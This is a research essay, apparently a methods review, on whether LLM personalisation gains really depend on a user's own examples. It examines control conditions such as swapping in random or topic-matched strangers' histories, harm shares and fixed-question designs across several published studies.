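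Similarity to past replies did rise in Chinese (from 0.631 to 0.789) and Japanese (from 0.483 to 0.725). Personal style could explain the increase, but short, casual replies from any participant might have had much the same effect.

The comparison lacks two conditions: the style instruction with no examples, and the style instruction with a fixed set of other participants' exchanges. The second would be easy to add, because the characters work through predefined questions and a few participants left out of the test could supply the examples. Without these conditions, we can tell that a history combined with an instruction to imitate it works better than the question alone, but not how much of the gain depends on whose history it is.

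### Audit: phone permissions

In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) asked 307 people whether they would let phone apps use their camera, location, contacts and so on, and collected 14,682 decisions. Each participant also wrote a short statement about their attitude to privacy. Adding this statement to the prompt raised GPT-4o's agreement with the person's decisions from 66.5% to 70.4%, and Mistral Medium 3's from 67.4% to 69.9%.

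The same control applies here, although the statement is a description rather than a set of examples. The study compares personal statements only with no statement, and the models may have responded largely to the general idea of caution. With the statements, GPT-4o wrongly allowed access in 10.4% of cases instead of 16.4% and wrongly refused it in 19.2% instead of 17.2%, so it refused about 8 percentage points more often overall. Giving every user the same typical privacy statement might have produced a similar shift.

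Some of the gain is probably still specific to the individual user. Agreement rose by up to 55 points for some users and fell by up to 33 for others. Among the ten users who gained most, Groschupp and colleagues found strongly worded statements that matched the person's choices, including one from someone who grants every permission an app requests. A typical, cautious statement would hardly have helped that person. The average gain of 2.5 to 3.9 points doesn't show how common such cases are.

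The researchers also tried few-shot prompting. They gave GPT-4o up to eight of the user's own decisions along with the statement, and tested it on the rest of the decisions. Agreement fell by about 1 point, as the model became even more likely to refuse. Without a comparison to a shared set of examples, this drop doesn't show whether the user's decisions contained useful personal information. If eight typical decisions by other people would have lowered agreement by 5 points, for example, then agreement was 4 points higher with the user's own decisions than it would have been with theirs.

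The data for that control already exist. Participants chose from 111 permission requests, each of which received between 90 and 209 decisions, and all but one had a majority answer. A shared set could contain four requests with a described situation and four without, with about half of the eight allowed, to match the users' own examples. The labels would be the majority answers of participants left out of the test, and the eight requests would have to be left out of everyone's scoring.

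## Another person's examples, chosen at random

A random-user swap gives each user examples from another person chosen at random, rather than a set shared by all users. Each user's examples still come from a single person, as in the own-examples condition. If a model predicts a shopper's ratings as well from a stranger's five reviews as from the shopper's own, it hasn't used anything particular to that shopper.

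### Carrying out the swap

Suppose 200 shoppers each have five past reviews in the prompt and one held-out rating to predict. A researcher:

1. runs the model with everyone's own reviews and scores the predictions;
2. shuffles the 200 sets of reviews among the shoppers so that nobody keeps their own;
3. runs the model again with the same test questions, instruction and settings;
4. scores the new predictions against the target user's held-out ratings, not the donor's;
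5. compares the two scores with each other and with the score for no examples.

The shuffle in step 2 is a derangement, a rearrangement in which nobody keeps their own examples. In groups of four or more, about 37% of random shuffles are derangements, so reshuffling until one appears usually takes only a few attempts. An ordinary shuffle leaves an average of one person with their own examples, whatever the size of the group. This hardly matters among 200 people, but among 21 it means that about 5% of the control group would have their own examples.

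A derangement uses each shopper's set of reviews exactly once, so both conditions contain the same 200 sets, with the same lengths, ratings and typos. They differ only in which set goes with which question. Picking a donor for each shopper independently would instead use some people's reviews several times and others' never.

The swap also keeps each record coherent, because five reviews by one stranger reflect one person's standards. A shared set with a different donor for each item, or with majority labels, mixes several people's standards. If a model does better simply because its examples agree with one another, a stranger's record gives it the same advantage as the shopper's own. A shared set from a single donor would also be coherent, but the whole result would depend on that donor, whereas the swap averages over 200 donors.

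The match holds only for the group as a whole, so a shopper who writes long reviews may get a donor who writes short ones. The donor's reviews will also usually be about other products, and that difference needs a separate correction.

The swap should replace all of a person's examples. When Romanova and colleagues replaced one or two of a journalist's six articles, accuracy changed by at most 0.5 points, whatever kind of donor they used. Replacing all six with a random user's articles lowered accuracy by 10.1 points. They also used the same derangement (a reassignment in which nobody keeps their own examples) throughout. Repeating the swap with several derangements would show how much the result depends on which users are paired.

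A fixed derangement can also mislead if the model is trained on the swapped histories. It pairs each user with the same donor every time, so the model can learn to recognise the user by the donor's history. Romanova and colleagues trained a model with each user's history replaced by that of a fixed, similar user. It scored 78.9%, almost as high as the 79.4% of a model trained on the right histories, but fell to 76.1% when they restored the users' own histories. They couldn't tell whether the model had learned to recognise users or had just adapted to the donors' articles. Prompting without training avoids this problem.

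### Other annotators' judgments

He and colleagues tried a version of the swap on actual preferences, using pairs of chatbot replies that 21 annotators per task had judged. The largest gain over a model without examples was 9.9 points, from 48.2% to 58.1%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on harmlessness when its prompt included eight of the annotator's judgments and spoken explanations.

The 9.9-point gain came from the best of 64 combinations of model, number of examples and type of example. After a correction for testing so many, only three combinations were significantly better than the same model without examples on harmlessness, and none were on helpfulness. The gain is also measured against a model given no examples, so it can't show whether it mattered whose examples the model was given.

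The study's control for this required no further model runs. Three annotators judged every conversation, so for most test items the researchers already had a prediction based on the examples of another annotator, the donor. They scored it against the target user's answer and averaged the scores where two donors were available. The donors change from item to item, so this isn't a derangement. Its advantage over swaps on LaMP is that the researchers had assigned conversations to annotators at random, so a donor's examples were no further from the test question in subject than the target user's own.

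The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four models and four types of example.

| Number of examples | Harmlessness: own | Harmlessness: others' | Advantage | Helpfulness: own | Helpfulness: others' | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.3 | 44.5 | −0.2 | 49.6 | 45.6 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 47.1 | 44.7 | 2.4 | 51.6 | 47.3 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 49.6 | 45.4 | 4.2 | 52.2 | 47.4 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 50.1 | 46.0 | 4.1 | 52.5 | 48.3 | 4.2 |

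He et al. write that the advantage of the annotator's own judgments over other people's is negligible with one example and grows with more, and they treat this growth as the sign of genuine personalisation. This holds for harmlessness but not for helpfulness, where the advantage is already 4.0 points with one example and 4.2 with eight. Going from one example to eight raised helpfulness accuracy by 2.9 points with the annotator's own judgments and by 2.7 with other people's, so nearly all the benefit of additional examples on that task was generic.

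The growth on harmlessness is also less clear than it looks, because of how the researchers chose the examples. The model first predicts whether the annotator has a preference and, if so, then predicts which reply they prefer. The researchers balanced the examples between "neutral" and "has a preference" for the first step, and between the two replies for the second. A single example can't be balanced because it shows only one of the two possible answers, and the model may just lean towards that answer. Going from one example to two, which accounts for 2.6 of the 4.3 points of growth, therefore changes the label mix as well as the amount of evidence.

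Chance also affected the results, because the researchers drew the examples only once for each annotator and combination. One annotator's harmlessness accuracy was 30.0% with one example, 44.2% with two, 77.5% with four and 60.7% with eight. It's unlikely that four more judgments made this person 17 points less predictable.

Balancing the labels also removes each person's base rates, such as how often they answer "neutral". This makes the comparison stricter, because with two or more examples, any advantage of a person's own examples over someone else's can't come from label frequencies alone. But the model loses one of the more stable facts about an annotator. Among the ten people who did both tasks, a person's share of neutral answers on one task correlated at 0.73 with their share on the other.

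A very simple rule uses only this fact and always predicts the annotator's own most frequent answer. Over all combinations, the models were 1.9 points worse than this rule on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness, and neither difference was significant. So the annotators' own examples did contain something that other people's lacked, but the models didn't clearly do better with them than the rule did.

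Two helpfulness annotators need a caveat. They chose "neutral" so rarely that the researchers skipped the first step for them, which meant the model could never predict "neutral". This adjustment is personal information, but it comes from the researchers and not from the examples. It can explain only part of the advantage on helpfulness, since own examples did better for 20 of the 21 annotators. (On harmlessness they did better for 15 of 21.)

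He and colleagues also looked at the items on which an annotator disagreed with the majority, about a fifth of the total. Always predicting the majority answer gets all of these wrong, while models given the annotator's examples were right 36.7% of the time on harmlessness and 36.0% on helpfulness. The researchers consider this accuracy unattainable from group-level information, but random guessing among three answers would be right 33.3% of the time.

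A better sign is that when the models departed from the majority on these items, they chose the annotator's answer 62 to 63% of the time, against 50% by chance. Even this may partly reflect the items, because if "neutral" is the obvious alternative for some pair of replies, a model might choose it whoever's examples it has seen. The predictions made with other annotators' examples already exist, and scoring them on these items alone would settle the question.

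### Strangers' personas

Byrne and colleagues ran the swap with written descriptions instead of raw examples. The model Qwen3-30B-A3B condensed each user's history into a persona with a short summary of preferences, up to six brief examples and up to six rules. The same model then used the persona to answer one held-out question for each of 200 test users per task. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

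| Information about the user | News accuracy | Rating error in stars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.645 (0.576–0.711) | 0.500 (0.420–0.585) |
| A random other user's persona | 0.665 (0.597–0.730) | 0.565 (0.475–0.660) |
| The target user's persona | 0.745 (0.685–0.805) | 0.450 (0.370–0.535) |

On news, a stranger's persona added 2 points (four more correct answers out of 200), and the user's own persona added another 8 (16 answers). Most of the gain was therefore specific to the user, although in the news task that includes which subjects a journalist covers. On ratings, a stranger's persona made predictions worse than using no persona, and the user's own persona made them only slightly better.

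The intervals overlap a good deal. Because the same users appear in every row, a paired test of own against random personas would be more sensitive than comparing the intervals. However, the paper's main paired tests compare each method with an optimised prompt. The news figures for no information and for a random persona are identical to those in *Bounded Personas Match Retrieval on Classification but Not Regression*, so the two papers probably use the same runs and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

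The study focused mainly on the optimised prompt, which MUSE produces by repeatedly rewriting the instruction for writing personas and keeping the versions whose personas best predict people's held-out answers. As a control, Byrne and colleagues ran the same search with mismatched histories. They used a derangement to shuffle the histories, so that each training user's persona was built from someone else's, but still scored it on the original user's answers. If the search had learned how to adapt to a person, it should have failed in this control.

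The prompt from the wrong pairings did about as well as the one from the correct pairings. On news it scored 0.740 against 0.765, a difference well within chance (p = 0.44), and on ratings both had an error of 0.425. The original, hand-written instruction was slightly better than either, with a score of 0.775 on news and an error of 0.400 on ratings.

Only the search used wrong pairings. At test time, every user's persona came from their own history, whichever prompt produced it, so this result isn't evidence that the model would do as well with someone else's history. The hand-written instruction already told the model to look for stable preferences, habits and typical examples. The search mostly turned this into a structured recipe and added general advice, such as to favour stable tastes over passing ones. A search can arrive at such advice as easily from wrong pairings as from right ones.

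Byrne and colleagues go further and conclude that the score guiding the search is insensitive to whether a history belongs to the right user. They tested the finished prompt on 30 users, and news accuracy was 0.833 with the right histories and 0.800 with the wrong ones. With two questions per user, that is a difference of two answers out of 60, and the interval for the difference runs from −5.0 to +11.7 points. This interval includes the 8-point difference between own and random personas among the 200 test users. The score may well have been too noisy for the search to use, but such a small test can't show that it was insensitive.

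The study's strongest method put the 20 most relevant entries from the user's history straight into the prompt, without a persona. It reached 0.790 on news and cut the rating error to 0.250, half the error with no profile. The study ran its random-user control only for personas, so we can't tell how much of this 0.250-star improvement required the user's own reviews. Twenty reviews by a stranger, with their ratings, might also teach a model a good deal about how review texts translate into stars. The most useful comparison would be to run the same retriever on a stranger's history.

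### Why a drop is not a benefit

Researchers often report only how far the score falls after the swap, but part of the fall may occur because the stranger's examples make the predictions worse. Suppose a model predicts a generous shopper's ratings correctly 60% of the time, both with no examples and with the shopper's own. Given a harsh stranger's reviews instead, it predicts lower ratings and is correct only 50% of the time. Accuracy falls 10 points after the swap, even though the shopper's own examples had not improved it.

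The harm share is the part of the fall that comes from the stranger's examples doing worse than none:

harm share = (none − random) / (own − random)

The same formula works for error measures because both differences switch sign. Byrne and colleagues' rating errors give (0.500 − 0.565) / (0.450 − 0.565), which is 0.065 / 0.115, or about 57%. So more than half of the apparent benefit of a user's own persona comes from someone else's persona increasing the error. This estimate is rough because the 0.065 difference represents only 13 stars of additional error over 200 reviews.

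| Study and task | Fall after the swap | Gain over no examples | Harm share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrne and colleagues, news | 8.0 points | 10.0 points | −25% |
| Byrne and colleagues, ratings | 0.115 stars | 0.050 stars | 57% |
| He and colleagues, harmlessness | 2.8 points | 2.5 points | about 10% |
| He and colleagues, helpfulness | 4.4 points | 1.9 points | about 57% |
| Romanova and colleagues, news, users in the training data | 11.0 points | 3.7 points | 66% |
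| Romanova and colleagues, news, new users | 7.9 points | 0.8 points | 90% |

(He and colleagues' shares are approximate because their no-examples scores cover all items and the swap only those with a second annotator.)

The last row covers users who weren't in the training data. Replacing their own history with a random stranger's lowered performance by almost 8 points, but their own history improved it by less than one point over no history, with an interval that includes zero. Anyone who ran only the swap would conclude that the model made good use of these people's histories.

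A negative share, as in the first row, means that even a stranger's examples helped. A share above 100% means that the user's own examples also did harm, but less than the stranger's. For example, if the rating error were 0.70 stars with no examples, 1.00 with the user's own and 1.50 with a stranger's, the share would be 0.80 / 0.50, or 160%.

The share also depends on the baseline model. In Romanova and colleagues' main news experiment, it is 52% when the baseline is trained with histories and tested without them, and 78% when the baseline is trained without histories.

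The harm share measures only net harm. A stranger's examples can show the model the answer format and scale while misleading it about the person. If the two effects cancel out, the share is zero even though the examples misled the model. Adding a shared set of examples with majority labels helps because it doesn't reflect any one stranger's quirks.

*Less Is Personal* presents a method that learns which of a user's past records to put in the prompt. It credits the selected records with user-specific value only if together they make the correct answer more likely than an empty profile does. It also scores a harmful replacement record as zero, so that a bad replacement can't make the user's own record look better. Applying this second rule roughly to Byrne and colleagues' averages leaves the user-specific gain on news at 8.0 points but reduces the gain on ratings from 0.115 stars to 0.050.

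### Donors from similar to dissimilar

A random donor may be very similar to the target user or very different, and averaging over many donors hides this variation. *PRIME* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2025) instead graded donors by their similarity to the target user. (This Zhang is not the lead author of *PersonaAgent*.) The study used posts from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. Given a new post and ten replies, the model had to find the reply that had persuaded the post's author.

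Their model represents each author with a written profile summary and a LoRA, a small add-on to the model's weights trained on the author's past discussions. The swap replaced both with another author's. For each target author, the researchers ranked the other 40 authors by how similar their posts were to the target's, and took donors from four levels: the most similar author, the third and fifth, the tenth and twentieth, and two from the dissimilar end.

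Every replacement for the author's own profile lowered the model's score. Surprisingly, the drop was largest with the most similar donors and shrank as donors became less similar. Zhang and colleagues suggest that two people who post about the same things may still find different replies convincing. A similar author's profile would then lead the model to apply the wrong preferences with confidence, while a dissimilar one would have little bearing on the post, so the model would rely on its general knowledge.

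This is plausible, and it would explain why the pattern is the reverse of that on news, where similar users' histories did far less damage than random ones. A journalist's subjects largely determine the category of the next article, but they needn't determine which arguments persuade the journalist. If this explanation is right, a more similar donor doesn't always produce a smaller drop, and part of a large drop may again be harm from the donor's examples.

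The evidence for the explanation is limited, though. There were only 41 authors and 133 test posts. The procedure allows one author to be the most similar to several others, so a few unhelpful donors could produce much of the effect. The "most similar" level also uses only one donor per author, while each of the other levels averages two.

The swap changed both the weights and the text, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop. We also can't assume that few-shot prompting would show a drop of the same size, because a model can ignore an irrelevant example in its prompt, but another person's LoRA changes every computation the model makes. The final version of the model had no past discussions in its prompt, because Zhang and colleagues found that including them lowered its scores.

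They had also filtered the test posts for difficulty. They had two models attempt each of 327 posts ten times without user history, and kept a post only if the right reply came first in at most 30% of the attempts and among the top three in at most half. This was meant to remove posts that anyone could answer from common sense or by picking the most popular kind of reply.

But the filter also lowers the no-history baseline, because it selects posts on which models without history did badly, partly through bad luck. The researchers later tested both filtering models and four others. One of the filtering models, Llama-3.1-8B, put the right reply in its top three 36.8% of the time without history and 45.8% with the full method, where chance is 30%. Some of this 9-point gain may come from the selection, since almost any change to a model can look like progress on questions chosen because the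 model failed them. A baseline that is too low also makes the harm share too small. Even with the wrong profile, Zhang and colleagues' model beat the no-history baseline. They credit the reasoning steps it had learned, but the filter could account for part of the lead. The comparison between own and donor profiles doesn't have this bias, because the filter used neither.

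## Another person's examples, matched on topic and labels

Swapping in a random person's examples changes the topic as well as the person, so researchers also use examples from another person that match on topic and labels. The apparent user-specific gain then depends heavily on how close the match is.

### Building a closer match

Romanova and colleagues built a series of increasingly similar replacements for journalists' six-article histories. They used an embedding model to turn each article into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then averaged the six lists to represent the journalist. They measured how similar two histories were by the cosine between their averages, which has a maximum of 1. Random pairs of journalists averaged 0.834, which leaves only a narrow range for closer matches.

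- Similar user: each journalist gets the history of one other journalist, under the pairing that makes the total similarity as high as possible. Every history still appears exactly once, as in a random derangement. The average similarity was 0.900.
- Composite: the researcher takes the 400 articles by other people that are closest to the journalist's average, and picks six of them one at a time. Each pick is the article that brings the average of the selection closest to the journalist's. This reached 0.948.
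- Label-matched composite: the procedure is nearly the same, but each replacement must have the same category as the article it replaces. If the journalist's third article is about politics, so is the third article in the composite. The similarity was 0.941, and the six articles came from 5.8 different people on average.

None of these procedures uses the correct answer to the test question. Using that answer to choose a donor could leak it into the prompt.

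"Similar" here means similar in subject. Zhang and colleagues' results on Change My View suggest that people who are similar in this sense may not have similar preferences. Before using a similarity measure, a researcher should check that people who score as similar tend to give similar answers on the task.

### What is left of the advantage on news

The main experiment used 1,605 test articles by 323 journalists and three separately trained versions of the model. The last column compares each condition with a separate model that had no histories in training or testing.

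| History given to the model | Accuracy (%) | Advantage of own history | Difference from the model trained without histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| The journalist's own | 79.4 | – | +2.3 |
| Label-matched composite | 78.4 | 0.9 | +1.4 |
| Closest composite | 78.2 | 1.2 | +1.1 |
| Similar user | 75.8 | 3.6 | −1.3 |
| None (hidden at test time) | 74.5 | 4.8 | −2.6 |
| Random user | 69.2 | 10.1 | −7.9 |

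The gain of 2.3 points over the model trained without histories is fairly consistent across the three runs (2.1, 2.1 and 2.6). However, repeating one training run of a related model with the same settings changed its accuracy by one point.

*Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (2026) examined recommender systems that learn how much weight each user gives to a product's images, text and sound. Shuffling these weights among users can also cause a large drop in performance, which makes the weights look strongly personal even when a single set for everyone would do better.

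The remaining 0.9 points are hard to distinguish from zero. Resampling runs and users gives an interval from 0.1 to 1.8, but an interval based only on the spread of the three runs goes from −0.3 to 2.1. How the composite is built matters about as much. Without label matching, the advantage averaged 1.4 points across three different builds and was 1.7 with another embedding model. Any figure from about 1 to 2 points is defensible for the advantage over a close composite, and a slightly lower one once the categories match too.

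Romanova and colleagues also built a composite that was only as close to the journalist as the similar user was, at about 0.90. It scored 75.8%, the same as the similar user's history, so whether the six articles all come from one person seems to matter little on this task.

### How much the categories explain

The histories in these conditions contained past articles without their categories. To see how much the categories alone conveyed, Romanova and colleagues gave the model six category names and no article text. It scored 76.7% with the journalist's own categories and 68.0% with a random user's. This 8.7-point gap is 86% of the 10.1-point gap for full histories.

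Compared with hiding the history, showing a stranger's categories lowered the score by 6.6 points and showing the journalist's own raised it by 2.1, so about three quarters of the gap between the two is harm from the stranger's categories. The result therefore doesn't show that categories supply 86% of the benefit of a person's history. Even with the journalist's own categories, the model did slightly worse than the one trained without histories (77.1%), and it had never seen bare category lists in training. The result is good evidence that a random swap does so much harm because it gives the model the wrong mix of subjects, but much weaker evidence about what makes a person's own history useful.

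The same pattern appears when the test articles are split by category. For 850 of them, the correct category also occurred among the journalist's six past articles, and there the journalist's own history raised accuracy by 9.7 points over a hidden one. For the other 755 it lowered accuracy by 0.7. The comparison with a similar user's history depends on who has covered the category:

| Where the correct category occurs | Test articles | Advantage of own history over a similar user's |
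|---|---|---|
| Only in the journalist's own history | 236 | 9.6 points |
| In both histories | 614 | 3.0 points |
| Only in the similar user's history | 183 | −4.6 points |

So a stranger's history helps the model more than the journalist's own when the stranger has covered the right subject. The model isn't just copying the most common category among the six past articles, though. Doing that would be right only 43.6% of the time, less than the 47.6% from always guessing the most common category overall.

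Near-copies don't explain the results either. Only one test article appeared word for word in its author's history. Without the 10% of test articles closest to their authors' histories, the advantage was still 3.7 points over a similar user and 0.8 over the closest composite.

On four other LaMP tasks, replacing the user's history with a random user's barely changed the scores, so Romanova and colleagues built no matched histories for them. Accuracy on citation choice changed by less than 0.1 points, and ROUGE-1 changed by 0.0002 on scholarly titles and 0.006 on headlines. The difference on product ratings was 0.01 stars. These tasks may still contain personal information that the compression or the training failed to pick up.

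### Users the model had not trained on

Of the 323 test journalists, 314 also had earlier articles in the training data. A trained model can therefore use a history in another way, by learning to recognise the journalist from the past articles and recalling what that person usually writes about. This would help a lot, because always predicting a journalist's most frequent category in the training data is right 67.5% of the time, without reading the new article.

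To check this, the researchers divided the journalists into two groups, trained a separate model on each, and tested each model on both groups. The table gives the advantage, in points, of using a journalist's own history, with 95% intervals.

| Compared with | Journalists in the training data | New journalists |
|---|---|---|
| Similar user | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 (−1.1 to 2.2) |
| Closest composite | 0.6 (−0.6 to 2.0) | 0.4 (−0.6 to 1.5) |
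| Label-matched composite | −0.1 (−1.2 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−1.5 to 0.5) |

For new journalists, their own examples have no clear advantage over those of even one similar person. This would fit the model having partly memorised the people it trained on. But the intervals for new and familiar journalists overlap, and each model trained on only half the people, so it may have learned less about using histories. A two-point advantage for new journalists is still possible. The 0.9-point advantage over a label-matched composite also disappeared in this experiment, even for familiar journalists, which is another reason not to rely on it.

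### The same histories as plain text

The version closest to few-shot prompting puts the six articles into the prompt as text, without training or compression. The model, Qwen2.5-3B, therefore cannot learn from this task who the journalists are.

| History in the prompt | Accuracy (%) | Difference from no history |
|---|---|---|
| The journalist's own | 66.2 | +5.5 |
| Similar user | 63.9 | +3.2 |
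| None | 60.7 | – |
| Random user | 58.3 | −2.4 |

A similar journalist's history yields 3.2 of the 5.5 points, about 58% of the total gain. By this comparison, the other 2.3 points, or about 37 more correct answers out of 1,605, are user-specific. With a random donor, the user-specific gain would have been 7.9 points.

These are probably the study's most relevant figures for anyone who personalises by prompting, but the 2.3 points have no interval and the conditions did not include a composite. In the trained model, replacing a similar user with a label-matched composite removed three quarters of the advantage, and the same change might shrink the 2.3 points considerably. The past articles also came without their categories, so the prompt showed what a journalist writes about but, unlike an ordinary few-shot prompt, contained no worked answers.

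### Replacing one record at a time

Swapping a person's whole history for someone else's gives one number for all the examples. *Less Is Personal* instead scores each record in a prompt, using matched records from other people. It uses these scores to train ENOUGH, a small program that selects the records and decides when to stop adding them.

The starting point is ℓ(S), the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the user's actual answer when the prompt contains the records S. Tokens are the word pieces in which a model reads and writes. For the record in position r, the method computes:

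own gain = ℓ(S) − ℓ(S without record r)

replacement gain k = ℓ(S with replacement k in position r) − ℓ(S without record r)

score of r = max(0, own gain) − average over k of max(0, replacement gain k)

Each record has three replacements. The set's score is the average over its records, or zero if the set doesn't make the answer more probable than an empty history does.

Suppose a model gives the correct rating a log-probability of −0.70 when its prompt contains four of the shopper's headphone reviews. Adding the shopper's fifth review raises this to −0.60, a gain of 0.10. Three other people's reviews of similar headphones, each tried in the fifth place, give −0.65, −0.66 and −0.74. Their gains are 0.05, 0.04 and −0.04, and the last counts as zero, so the average is 0.03. The shopper's fifth review scores 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07.

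A record can score low even when the model uses the person's preferences. If all five reviews show that the shopper is harsh, replacing one has little effect because the other four still show it. Romanova and colleagues found a similarly small effect when they replaced one or two of six articles. Record-by-record scores are good for choosing examples, but adding them up can understate how much the whole history helps.

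The replacements match the original records on task, the content that came before the user's answer, relevance to the new question, length and, where available, date, but not on the answer. Three acceptable replacements existed for 87.5% of the records, and the comparison leaves out the rest. On the matched features, the averages for original and replacement records differed by about 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for records from random users.

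The main test used Qwen3.5-9B on six LaMP tasks. The table shows how much each set of records raised the correct answer's average log-probability per token, compared with no history.

| Records in the prompt | Gain per token |
|---|---|
| The target user's | 0.041 |
| Matched records from other users | 0.024 |
| Records with their answers shuffled | 0.018 |
| Records from random other users | 0.012 |
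| Another user's whole profile | 0.005 |

A gain of 0.041 makes each token of the correct answer about 4% more probable on average. Matched records from other people produce 59% of that gain, so 0.017 is user-specific. With random donors, the user-specific part would have been 0.029. The similarity between the 59% here and the 58% from the news prompts is largely a coincidence, since the tasks, the measure and the kind of match all differ.

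The results for shuffled answers suggest that pairing each past situation with its own answer matters here, whereas Wu and colleagues found that it made little difference on most of their tasks. This may be partly because the models differ greatly in size.

ENOUGH selected records partly for their predicted advantage over matched replacements, so the 0.017 gap is probably wider than it would be for records from ordinary retrieval. But the gap could also be understated, because the 12.5% of records without a good match may be the most unusual ones and could carry the most individual information. The practical difference is also small. On an index of the usual task scores, with the user's own records at 100, matched records scored 99.1 and random ones 98.5.

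### When matching removes the preference

Matching examples on topic and labels may remove the difference the researcher wants to measure. A shopper who cares about sound quality might review studio headphones, but other people who review them probably care about sound quality too. If their reviews work as well as the shopper's own, the model may still have used the shopper's preference, which the other reviewers share. Matching on labels makes this problem worse, because a person's film tags reflect how they see films, and a composite of other people's examples with the same tags reproduces much of that view.

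Epidemiologists call this problem overadjustment or overmatching. *The curse of dimensionality*, a paper on childhood diarrhoea in Kenya, describes matched sets in which nearly everyone has had the same exposure, which leaves little to compare. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, discuss the related mistake of adjusting for a mediator, which is a step on the path from cause to effect. Here the path would run from the person, through what they write about, to the model's score. If the whole effect runs through the mediator, adjusting for it makes the estimate exactly zero.

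The error can also go the other way, making an effect look larger. In a simulation by Smit and colleagues, higher education raised the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points overall. It lowered the risk by reducing smoking but raised it by other routes. Adjusting for smoking removed only the protective route, so the estimate rose to 13 points. The same can happen with a person's history when its topics put it at a disadvantage. Zollo and colleagues' simulated users did slightly worse with their own off-topic examples than with on-topic examples from similar users, so matching on topic would have made their own examples look better.

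Whether matching is a mistake therefore depends on the question. Matching on subject is right for testing whether the model has learned anything about a journalist beyond their beat. *Matching with Text Data* (Mozer, Miratrix and colleagues, 2018) similarly compares thirteen news sources on articles about the same stories, to look for political bias beyond the choice of what to cover. But that choice can itself be biased, and the comparison deliberately excludes that bias.

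A closely matched swap can mislead if the question is whether a company needs people's histories at all, because the researcher has to look at the target user's own history to find a similar user or assemble a composite. A company that had stored nothing about this journalist couldn't have built the composite that came within 0.9 points. The 0.9 points are only what the journalist's particular articles add once their subjects and categories are known, so the journalist's data as a whole may be worth more. A better test of whether a company needs histories is to compare against a shared set of examples, or against other people's records retrieved using only the new question.

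The usual safeguard is to match only on features fixed before the person answered. *Statistical matching for conservation science* gives an equivalent rule for studies of protected land, which is to match on features that predate the protection or never change. *Less Is Personal* follows this rule by ignoring past answers, whereas a label-matched composite breaks it. A label-matched result is still useful as the strictest test, but it shouldn't be the only estimate.

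The rule preserves differences in how people answer, but not in what they choose to answer about. It works best when the researcher assigns the items, as He and colleagues did with their conversations, because the items then reveal nothing about the person. It works less well on LaMP, where the model predicts headlines for articles the journalists wrote themselves and ratings for reviews the shoppers wrote themselves. It hardly applies to LaMP's tweet task, where each past record is only a tweet, with no earlier situation to match on.

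No single degree of matching is right for every question, so it makes sense to report several. Research on identifying authors has done this for some time. In *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) gave models a Reddit comment and asked which of two others had the same author. A model trained without any control for topic was right 78% of the time when the wrong option came from anywhere on Reddit, 66% when it came from the same forum, and 59% when it came from the same conversation. Guessing gives 50%, so most of the model's apparent skill at recognising authors was skill at recognising topics.

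A model trained on pairs from the same conversation scored 70%, 69% and 68% on the same three tests, so the hardest test contained a fair amount of information about the author that the other model had not learned to use. Similarly, a small gain over matched donors shows that the model being tested got little from the person's examples, but a better model might get more from the same history.

Topic can also help identify a person. Aggazzotti and Smith (2025), in *A stylometric analysis of speaker attribution from speech transcripts*, note that someone who always talks about cameras is easy to identify unless everyone else in the data does too. They used phone calls with assigned topics, which let them control for topic at three levels, and their own model did best at the strictest level. So a score needn't fall as the match gets tighter, and a researcher can't infer the result under strict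 control from the result under loose control.

Closer matching also reduces coverage. Mozer and colleagues point out that matching on more features leaves fewer documents with a match, and that the result then applies only to those documents. They recommend having people read some of the pairs, since a reader can quickly judge whether two texts are about the same thing. For personal histories, the same check would show whether a "similar" donor resembles the target user or only uses the same vocabulary.

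## The same questions for everyone, with only the answers changed

Matching other people's examples on topic is always approximate, but a researcher who collects new data can avoid the problem by asking every participant the same questions. Two people's prompts then differ only in the answers.

Changing only the answers works best when people choose from a fixed list, such as two chatbot replies to the same question. The prompt should show both replies and mark the chosen one. If it shows only the chosen reply, a different choice also changes the text in the prompt, and the new text may be longer or better written.

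### Four versions of the answers

The researcher keeps the questions fixed and fills in one of four sets of answers: the target user's own, another participant's, the majority answers of the other participants, or the target user's answers with each one reversed or all of them shuffled among the questions. The model then predicts the target user's held-out answers.

| Answers in the prompt | If the model uses only format and topic | If the model uses the person's preferences |
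|---|---|---|
| The target user's own | Better than no examples | Better than no examples, including where people disagree |
| Another person's | As good as the user's own | Worse where the two people disagree |
| The majority's | As good as the user's own | Worse for people with unusual tastes, about equal for typical people |
| The user's own, shuffled | As good as the user's own | Worse, because some answers are now wrong |
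| The user's own, reversed | As good as the user's own | Worst, with some predictions switching to the opposite answer |

A model that has picked up only shared preferences will also do worse with reversed answers, because they contradict what nearly everyone likes. Reversal therefore tests whether the model uses the answers at all. Testing whether it matters whose answers they are requires a comparison with another person's answers or the majority's.

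### Two people who disagree on two choices

Suppose Ana and Ben each choose between two chatbot replies to four questions.

| Question | Reply A | Reply B | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I descale a kettle? | Numbered steps | One dense paragraph | A | A |
| Why is the sky blue? | A page of physics | Two sentences | B | A |
| Is mouldy bread safe to eat? | A rude answer | A polite answer | B | B |
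| What should I do in Lisbon? | One suggestion | Ten suggestions | A | B |

Ana and Ben each chose A twice and B twice, so the model can't distinguish them by label frequency. Their prompts are identical for the kettle and bread questions. If the model predicts different answers for them to a fifth question, the difference must come from the sky and Lisbon questions, where Ana chose the short reply and Ben the long one. The other two choices may still help the model, for example by showing that people like polite replies, but they provide the same information about both people.

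Suppose people like Ana and people like Ben would each repeat their own choice 90% of the time. Ana's answer about the kettle is equally likely from either type (0.9 / 0.9 = 1). Her answers about the sky and Lisbon are each nine times as likely from her type as from Ben's (0.9 / 0.1 = 9). Together, her four answers are 81 times as likely from her type (1 × 9 × 1 × 9 = 81), entirely because of the two questions on which she and Ben disagree.

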